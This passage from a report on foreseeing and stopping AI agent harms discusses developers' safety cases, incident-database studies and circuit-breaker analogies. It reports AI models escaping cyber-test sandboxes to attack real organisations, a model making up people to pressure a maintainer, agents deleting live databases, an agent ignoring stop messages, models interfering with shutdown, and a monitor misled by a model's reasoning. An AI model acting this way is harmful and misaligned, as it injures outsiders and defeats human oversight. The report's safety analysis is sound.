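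Anthropic therefore argued only that the model was bad at acting covertly and reliably. It combined this argument with evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt serious harm and that monitoring would probably catch an attempt. In one test, the model had to do a secret side task while writing out its reasoning at length. Anthropic reported that it succeeded without detection about 3.8 per cent of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. That rate is low, but an agent in heavy use could have thousands of opportunities.

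Anthropic acknowledged that none of its tests directly measured the tasks involved in the routes to harm it had identified, and that it couldn't rule out sandbagging. It also disclosed that, by mistake, the software that scored the model could see its written reasoning in about 8 per cent of the episodes in one stage of training. This might have taught the model to keep secrets out of that reasoning, which would make one of Anthropic's main ways of monitoring the model less reliable.

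Anthropic's argument, like DeepMind's, is limited in scope. The company excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse from this risk, so an accident like CrowdStrike's wouldn't count even if a Claude model caused it.

METR's reviews show how much these conclusions now depend on other evidence. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have recognised the alignment tests, and noted minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

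In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research in key fields. The argument that a model was not capable enough to cause severe harm could therefore still persuade an outside reviewer in 2026, although Anthropic already had a more capable model than the one reviewed.

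Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but it wasn't slowing development broadly.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that version 3 of Google's safety framework, from September 2025, still refers to tests of whether a model lacks stealth and situational awareness, but describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and its capability levels as illustrative.

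Outside review is becoming more common, but it is still mostly up to the developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August report when the blogger thezvi discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

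## What records of AI agent incidents show

When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026, it cited things its models had already done. Safety arguments and hazard lists are predictions. Past incidents let us check whether anyone could have predicted the harm or how it would happen.

### A study of 695 failures

Two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, summarise reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. Together they held 3,754 records in June 2026. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used these records in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) to study how agents fail the people around them.

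A search by product name, by tag and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles found 950 candidate incidents after duplicates were removed. Checking each one against its linked sources ruled out 255. Of these, 135 didn't involve a real agent, 52 involved no actual failure, and 68 involved a problem that wasn't between the agent and people, such as a dispute over training data. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

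Wang and colleagues described what broke down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times until they had 12 "failure modes", several of which can occur in one incident. They also sorted the incidents by the agent's autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each of the agent's contributions, while at high autonomy the agent takes the lead and people delegate, approve or watch.

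| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or who checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects other actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 63 | 25 |
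| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Behavioural drift: the agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Dependency: people come to rely on the agent for emotional support or judgement | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
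| Failed intervention: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person doesn't work | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct what happened | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility: the user can't see what the agent is doing or plans to do | 38 | 19 | 19 |

All 12 failure modes turned up at both levels of autonomy. An example of an undetected failure at low autonomy is the report with invented references that Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department for A$440,000. At high autonomy, an agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the error, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. A firm that gives its agent more autonomy can therefore keep its list of failure types, but it has to reassess how much damage each type could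 do.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that lowering autonomy changes how a system fails instead of preventing the failure. Their incident counts can't establish this, because nobody knows how many tasks at each level of autonomy went well. They also use "agent" broadly, to include companion chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, and 65 per cent of the incidents were at low autonomy. Much of the record therefore concerns systems quite unlike an office agent with a mailbox.

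### Eggs, a database and an outage

The study's examples of boundary violation include an unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator. A journalist had asked the agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31.

Nobody could have predicted that particular order. But OpenAI had foreseen unwanted spending as a kind of harm, since it had trained the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. It was also easy to foresee how the harm could happen, because the agent could open a shop's website and charge a card. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent able only to report prices would have returned a list. Limiting the agent's reach would therefore have prevented a harm that its training didn't, which fits poorly with their argument about autonomy.

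Two better-known cases also involved agents that did more than people wanted, although Wang and colleagues use them to illustrate other modes. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database. The founder had ordered a freeze on all changes, and so had foreseen the kind of harm and, roughly, how it could happen. Wang and colleagues classify this case as insufficient control. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete the database.

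The other case is the study's example of overextended authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was working on a bug at AWS, the company's cloud-computing business. It had the elevated permissions of the engineer it was working for, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

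AWS had clearly foreseen outages, because a two-person rule is meant to prevent them. How this outage would happen was harder to foresee than in the other two cases, since each permission made sense for the engineer who held it. But anyone who gave the agent its own row in an access matrix would probably have found the problem without having to guess what Kiro would do. The outage was at least the second such disruption within months, and AWS tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

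These judgements benefit from hindsight. Picking out a route in advance from hundreds of other things that might go wrong is much harder than calling it foreseeable after reading about it. Still, none of the three cases required an idea that the people involved couldn't have understood.

Other incidents in the study come closer to what the argument about smarter agents predicts. One coding agent submitted a change to a software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the volunteer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Someone listing the hazards of a coding agent would think of bugs and deleted files, but might well not think of damage to a stranger's reputation. In another case, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list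 and couldn't restore their place.

Both harms are easy to understand once someone describes them, but they were hard to foresee because they fell on people who had nothing to do with the task. Analysts using STPA would miss both if they listed only their own losses.

### Incidents that neither collection holds

The AIAAIC repository had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title, and the AI Incident Database had 16. Together they held 30 different incidents, only 6 of which were in both.

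The method for estimating how many hazards two teams both missed also works here. The AI Incident Database held 6 of AIAAIC's 20 incidents, or 30 per cent. If the database's 16 incidents were also 30 per cent of all such incidents, the total would be about 53 (16 ÷ 0.3). The two collections together held 30 different incidents, which would leave about 23 in neither.

The figure is very rough because it depends on only six shared incidents. With four it would have been 80, and with nine it would have been 36. Both collections rely on press coverage and so tend to pick up the same famous cases, which probably lowers the estimate. The comparison may also have missed some shared incidents because only one collection used the word "agent" in the title, which would raise it. The estimate covers only incidents that could have reached these collections, so it leaves out any that a company kept to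 itself.

### How many failures would be of a new kind

Missing incidents matter less for foresight if they resemble the ones already on the list. Wang and colleagues tested this by checking a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over. The sample contained 23 incidents that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total and found about three quarters of the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing 12 modes.

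This result limits how common new kinds of failure could be among the missed incidents. If a share *s* of them were of a new kind, the chance that 23 randomly chosen ones would all fit the old modes would be (1 − *s*)²³. That chance is about 5 per cent when *s* is 12 per cent, and smaller for any larger share. By the usual 95 per cent standard, then, at most about 12 per cent of the missed incidents, or roughly 28 out of 230, were of a new kind. The true share could easily be zero, but it could also be 3 per cent, which would have given the same result about half the time.

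Few hazard lists come with such a figure, and this one is encouraging, but it partly results from how broad the modes are. "Boundary violation" covers both an unwanted box of eggs and an attack on a stranger's reputation, and the researchers who wrote the definitions also decided whether the 23 incidents fitted them. More importantly, the modes describe what went wrong between an agent and people, not how the harm came about. If the evolutionary search that turned its transistors into a radio had been an agent in this study, that result would probably have counted as a boundary violation too. An agent could therefore cause harm in a way that nobody had thought of without adding a new mode to the list.

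A list of narrower categories takes longer to complete. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied 163,487 posts from Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. They drew up a first list of failure types from 120 posts describing failures. They then had a language model look for missing types in larger and larger samples, up to 16,350 posts, and checked its suggestions themselves. They stopped when the search found nothing new. By then they had 23 types, six of which, or about a quarter, had been missing from the first list. A firm with a few months' experience of its own agent would probably have seen fewer than 120 failures.

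Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to describe a time an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific, relevant failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. The participants then read short scenarios, and for every category, at least one person reported having experienced it. For example, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it.

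The number is low partly because each person was asked to describe a single experience. But if people recognise many more failures than they can recall, staff should compare their own list with other people's before deciding that it is complete. Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that checklists narrow people's ideas, which suggests that staff should write their own list first.

### Tests that went beyond their limits

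Most of the agents in these collections simply made mistakes. A stronger test of foresight comes from a series of 2026 incidents in which highly capable models, deliberately acting as hackers, attacked targets their testers hadn't meant them to attack.

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. They usually turn off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model this way, so they depend on other limits to keep the attack inside the exercise.

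On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment isolated from the internet and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The isolation was in force, but the software had a flaw that nobody had known about, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Because of these limits, even experts working on site could reconstruct only part of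 what had happened.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It began on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. In August it found a fourth, in a set of records that the first search had missed. Anthropic had relied on the tests having no internet access, and had told the models that they had none. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

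The models broke into the systems of several real organisations. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, obtained credentials, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which people install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

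The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth, from January, went unnoticed for about seven. Two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before their public release. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. Separate software did keep the agents away from AISI's other systems, but to protect everyone else, AISI was in effect relying on the restraint that the models had learned in training.

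That restraint failed in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and made up people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its network. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

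Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds some milder cases from evaluations and everyday work inside the company. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Several of these limits were in force but failed to stop it. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

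### Known kinds of failure

The actions of these agents were often striking, but the reasons why the limits didn't hold were mostly familiar:

| Incident | Limit that people relied on | Why it didn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test | Isolation from the internet | Undiscovered software flaw |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Misconfiguration |
| AISI's test | The models' restraint | Nothing enforced it |
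| Anthropic's website cases | Restrictions on sites and tools | Weak or incomplete enforcement |

Misconfiguration is among the most ordinary computer failures. Someone could have prevented Anthropic's four incidents by checking whether the test machines had an internet connection, without predicting what a superhuman hacker would do with one. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have revealed the problem sooner. A firm can similarly check its office agent's spending limit by trying to charge $501 to an account with a $500 limit.

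AISI's mistake was relying on an outdated forecast. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Forecasts about the chess odds bots went out of date in the same way.

OpenAI's case is the best support for the argument about smarter agents, because the limit was working as its designers intended and the models found a way through that they hadn't known about. But security engineers routinely assume that their software contains undiscovered flaws. OpenAI couldn't have listed this flaw, but it could have asked what the models would be able to reach if the isolation failed. Foreseeing that the isolation may have a flaw is much easier than finding the flaw, and it is enough to justify adding a second barrier.

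In all of these cases, people could have named the kind of harm in advance. Anyone who sets a capable hacker to work can foresee that it may break into the wrong system. They were worse at foreseeing how far the models would go. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that it had already reported milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, so the four incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, but they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. AISI also said that the behaviour went further than it had anticipated. The Space Shuttle's managers similarly foresaw a crash but badly misjudged its probability.

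Agents in AISI's test also took a more novel route. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Most of the frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository* would have had no category for this.

Most of these failures were foreseeable, but that does not show that people can reliably foresee such failures. Anthropic and AISI employ specialists in this subject and still missed ordinary problems. Anthropic admits that its tests before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Each of those conditions is easy to imagine, but such conditions can combine in a great many ways. An ordinary firm should expect to miss more than these organisations did.

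### Explanations that changed

Incident reports also contain people's theories about what went wrong, which are less reliable than the events they record. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since the models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. By September, it thought instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on with the task, and it said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

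In one experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 partway through the PyPI incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated versions of AISI's test, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies. A firm therefore can't check whether its agent would respect a limit by asking it. AISI (2026) says in its October account that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

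The change of explanation affects which harms people should expect. If misconfiguration was the whole problem, closing the connection solves it, but if the models were also reckless, similar trouble could appear wherever a model has a hard task and a weak limit. Anthropic tested the second explanation with coding tasks unrelated to hacking. Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, almost never did.

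Those results also show that incident records can be used to turn past surprises into tests. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so it's unclear how they would behave in a real one.

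Past incidents are a much poorer guide to how often something will happen. Anthropic's first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In AISI's test the figure was 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, nearly 2,000 times higher. The two aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic counted break-ins and AISI counted any unsanctioned action. AISI's agents also had open internet access and a very hard task, and faulty instructions sometimes made it appear that there was no permitted solution. Still, a forecast of AISI's rate based on Anthropic's would have been far too low, even though the same model featured in both.

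### Failures that nobody noticed

An incident enters the record only if somebody notices and reports it. Anthropic might not have looked for its incidents in July if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own, and two of the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. This is fairly strong evidence that its records contain none, but few organisations have searched theirs so thoroughly.

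A capable model can also make its failures harder to notice without trying to hide them. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, in which an AI model reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. (A newer system that blocks actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.)

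This selection could make strange failures look much rarer than they are. Suppose one failure in five happens by a route nobody had thought of, and people notice 90 per cent of ordinary failures but only 10 per cent of these strange ones. Out of 1,000 failures, they would record 720 ordinary ones and 20 strange ones. Strange failures would then make up less than 3 per cent of the record instead of 20 per cent, and a random sample of 23 recorded incidents would more likely than not contain none. The 12 per cent limit calculated from the 695-incident study would be correct for recorded failures but too low for all failures.

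Nobody has measured these detection rates, but Mittal and colleagues found that the failures users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because journalists and Reddit users are more likely to write about an odd failure than a dull one. Strange failures would then be over-represented among those that people notice, but unnoticed failures would still go unreported.

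A more capable system might also fail in different ways from the systems in the record. Many of the 695 incidents involved agents that misread a request or carried out an instruction badly. These incidents are good evidence about careless agents, which firms will go on using, but they provide little evidence about a system that looks for routes its overseers haven't listed. The hacking tests are more relevant because the models searched for ways around obstacles. But there were few such tests, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four incidents.

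Records of harm also contain many limits that failed and very few that worked. When a payment provider declines a charge above the limit, or software stops an agent from deleting mail, there is usually no harm and nothing for a journalist to report. Firms could fill much of this gap by counting the blocked actions in their own logs. Neither collection records whether there was an approval step, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result.

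## Whether people can stop a system before the harm is done

Those missing details matter because people who can stop an agent don't have to foresee everything it might do. They can try to notice the harm in time and undo it. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is deployed, not only on its model.

A simple formula shows how much each delay costs:

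*L* = *r* × (*D* + *S*) + *U*

Here *L* is the total loss and *r* is the damage per minute while the system runs. *D* is the minutes until somebody notices the harm, and *S* is the minutes from then until the system stops. *U* is any further loss from actions that nobody can undo after the stop. The formula is only a rough guide, because real accidents rarely do damage at a steady rate. But people can use it without knowing how the harm will happen.

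Staff can stop the office agent within ten minutes of an alarm, so *S* is 10. But if they check the account once a week, *D* can be as long as 10,080 minutes. An instant switch would shorten the total by only 0.1 per cent, while daily checks would shorten it by about 86 per cent.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, people at Knight Capital noticed early that a trading system was malfunctioning, but the firm still lost over $460 million on the system's trades. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. The old code on that server no longer kept track of which orders it had filled, so it went on buying and selling. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders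 into more than 4 million trades.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the delay was in the response. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At that rate, five minutes of diagnosis cost about $50 million. In one attempted repair, the engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the faulty old code there too.

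Knight's staff could also have caught the problem before it cost the firm any money. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning the error, and the market didn't open until 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but nothing stopped the trading when the account went over it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The total grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight eventually lost about 7 per cent of the size of its positions. The same percentage loss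 on a $2 million position would have been about $140,000, plus the cost of any orders already on their way to the market.

The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that problem but didn't consider more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders, whatever their cause. In effect, it addressed one cause of loss without limiting how much it could lose from others.

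The office agent's spending cap is much better because the payment provider enforces it. If the agent malfunctions and spends 50 dollars every second, it reaches the 500-dollar limit after ten seconds. If staff press the stop button ten minutes after the malfunction begins, they save nothing more that day, but without the cap the agent would have spent 30,000 dollars by then.

### When the damage comes before the stop

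A quick stop can also come too late for those already affected. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that came online after that were safe, but withdrawing the update didn't repair the ones that had already crashed.

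Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, reported Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices. That averages about 109,000 for each minute the update was available. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Most of this belongs in *U* in the formula.

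CrowdStrike had trusted an automatic check that contained a bug, partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked. It has since promised to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers, which can limit the damage from a bug that nobody predicted. If the first stage had reached 1 per cent of the affected machines and somebody had noticed the crashes before the second, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

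AI agents can do damage even faster. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent had run into a problem with a credential while working in a test environment, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.

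Crane contacted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes, which is fast for a person, but the deletion had finished long before. The backups appeared to be gone too, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover anything. Meanwhile, customers were arriving at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings.

Railway eventually recovered the data, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Abdelwahab adds that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that used its older interface did not. Railway has now extended the delay to programs.

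This change helps much more than a faster stop button could. Nobody can reliably react within nine seconds, but a customer who notices after ten minutes now has almost two days left to reverse the deletion. Railway didn't need to foresee why an agent might delete a database, only that somebody might regret a deletion. The firm could do the same with the office agent's drafts by holding every letter for an hour after a clerk pressed "send". But the delay wouldn't help with a mistake that nobody noticed within the hour, and some letters can't wait that long.

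### Stopping on the outcome

Stock exchanges can halt trading even if nobody has noticed or understood the problem. A *circuit breaker* does this automatically when prices fall by a set amount. In the US, the market-wide breaker trips when the S&P 500 share index falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close, as Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* explains. The same rule applies whether the cause is a pandemic, a war or a software bug.

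Regulators introduced the US circuit breaker after the crash of 1987. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that it tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997, and then on four days in March 2020. A study of those four days by WFE, the exchanges' trade group, found that on average selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. It also found that traders tended to hold back before a halt. Critics had worried that traders would instead rush to sell and so trigger the halt, which is known as the "magnet effect". The evidence is useful, but it comes from an industry group and covers only four days in one unusual month.

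South Korea's trading halts in 2026 had less clear results. On 4 March, its exchange halted trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, was down 8.1 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates circuit breaker on KOSPI, KOSDAQ* (2026). Shares still fell 12 per cent that day, as MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) reported. Five days later the circuit breaker halted trading again, and the fall began to ease afterwards, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker... KOSDAQ Down 5%* (2026). Nobody can tell from either day what would have happened without a halt, since falls sometimes get worse or ease on their own. The halt on 13 July was the seventh of the year, according to Financial News' *KOSPI triggers circuit breaker after sharp sell-off in electronics and chip stocks* (2026), and there was another on 28 July.

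A circuit breaker therefore caps how far prices can fall before a pause, but not how far they fall in total. It gives people time to think, which also helped the chess players who faced an engine playing with fewer pieces.

A circuit breaker also has to measure the right thing. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent, but they never tripped the market-wide breaker, which tracks the whole index. A breaker on Knight's own positions would have tripped almost immediately. A firm could similarly pause its office agent whenever the agent offers more than twice the usual daily amount in refunds. The staff would have to accept some false alarms. They would also have to think of measuring refunds, but that is much easier than listing every reason the agent might offer one.

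### Whether the system lets itself be stopped

Attempts to stop an AI system can fail. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. It began deleting them anyway, and it kept going when she tried to stop it.

Screenshots described by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, show Yue sending messages from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. Yue wrote on X, "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." The post had almost 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

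Yue had tried the same instruction on a small test inbox, where it worked. The real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's record of the conversation, and it lost the original instruction in the process. That loss explains why the deletions began, but not why the agent ignored four minutes of new messages. A stop command sent as a message works only if the agent follows it, while ending the program from the computer doesn't need the agent's cooperation.

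A more capable agent might have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't finish its task once it's off. In experiments, some language models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms to finish a task, although the results varied a lot with the model and its instructions.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied when an agent would have a reason to let a person switch it off. Its goal is to do what its human overseer wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the overseer decide whether to switch it off.

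Suppose the office agent is deciding whether to send a letter. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the letter would be worth 100 dollars to the firm and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost the firm 80 dollars. The manager knows which is true.

| Agent's choice | Letter is good (60%) | Letter is bad (40%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it | +100 | −80 | +28 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
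| Let the manager decide | +100 | 0 | +60 |

The manager will use the off switch only when the letter is bad, so the agent does best by leaving the switch alone, and nobody has to force it to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent like this never does worse, on average, by letting a perfectly rational person decide, and that it does better by deferring when it's unsure whether the action is good.

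The main objection is that the agent's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more confident. Managers make mistakes, so deferring sometimes leads to a worse result. In the example, the agent still does better by deferring as long as the manager is wrong less than about 35 per cent of the time. But if it becomes 99 per cent sure that the letter is good, it defers only to a manager who is wrong less than 0.8 per cent of the time. Going ahead may do little harm when the agent's confidence is justified, but the agent would also go ahead when it is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need the switch.

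Ryan Carey made this objection precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), with examples in which an agent loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made errors in describing what people value. Carey suggested relying on weaker assumptions, such as that one small part of the system, which engineers have verified, is correct. It's also unclear whether any current language model pursues its overseer's wishes the way the game assumes. The game is best read as showing that having a goal doesn't necessarily make an agent resist shutdown.

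A firm can avoid much of this problem by putting the switch outside the agent's reach. The payment provider can cancel the card and the email provider can close the account without the agent's cooperation. But the firm must also stop anything the agent has started elsewhere. If the agent has spent its 500 dollars on a rented server, a program there may keep running after the staff have switched off the office computer.

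### Whether supervisors keep watching

Every manual stop also depends on somebody paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. Users often have to approve one request after another and eventually stop reading closely, which is called "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans, messages and code faster than anyone can review them, so experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

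In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them less prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing happens with AI agents, and that it may get worse if developers train new models on the approvals of inattentive users.

Suppose a clerk reviews 200 of the office agent's requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. The clerk will meet a harmful one about every 50 working days, after approving roughly 10,000 harmless ones. If a better agent makes one harmful request in 100,000, the gap grows to 500 working days, or about two years. Each request is then less likely to be harmful, but the clerk is probably less likely to catch one that is.

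Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws much of its evidence from users' own reports or from other kinds of automation. It makes a good case that attention declines, but doesn't establish how many minutes this adds to *D* for a particular agent. Knight's 97 unread emails also support the claim that attention declines, as does AISI's test of hacking agents, in which general security monitoring raised the alarm only after about three days.

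Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them work out again what the agent is doing. They want organisations that use agents to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills in the work itself. A firm could also add fake harmful requests to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. If one request in 50 is a fake, the clerk sees four fakes a day, compared with one real harmful request every ten weeks. The firm would have to make sure that an approved fake can't do any damage.

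### Harm that gives no sign

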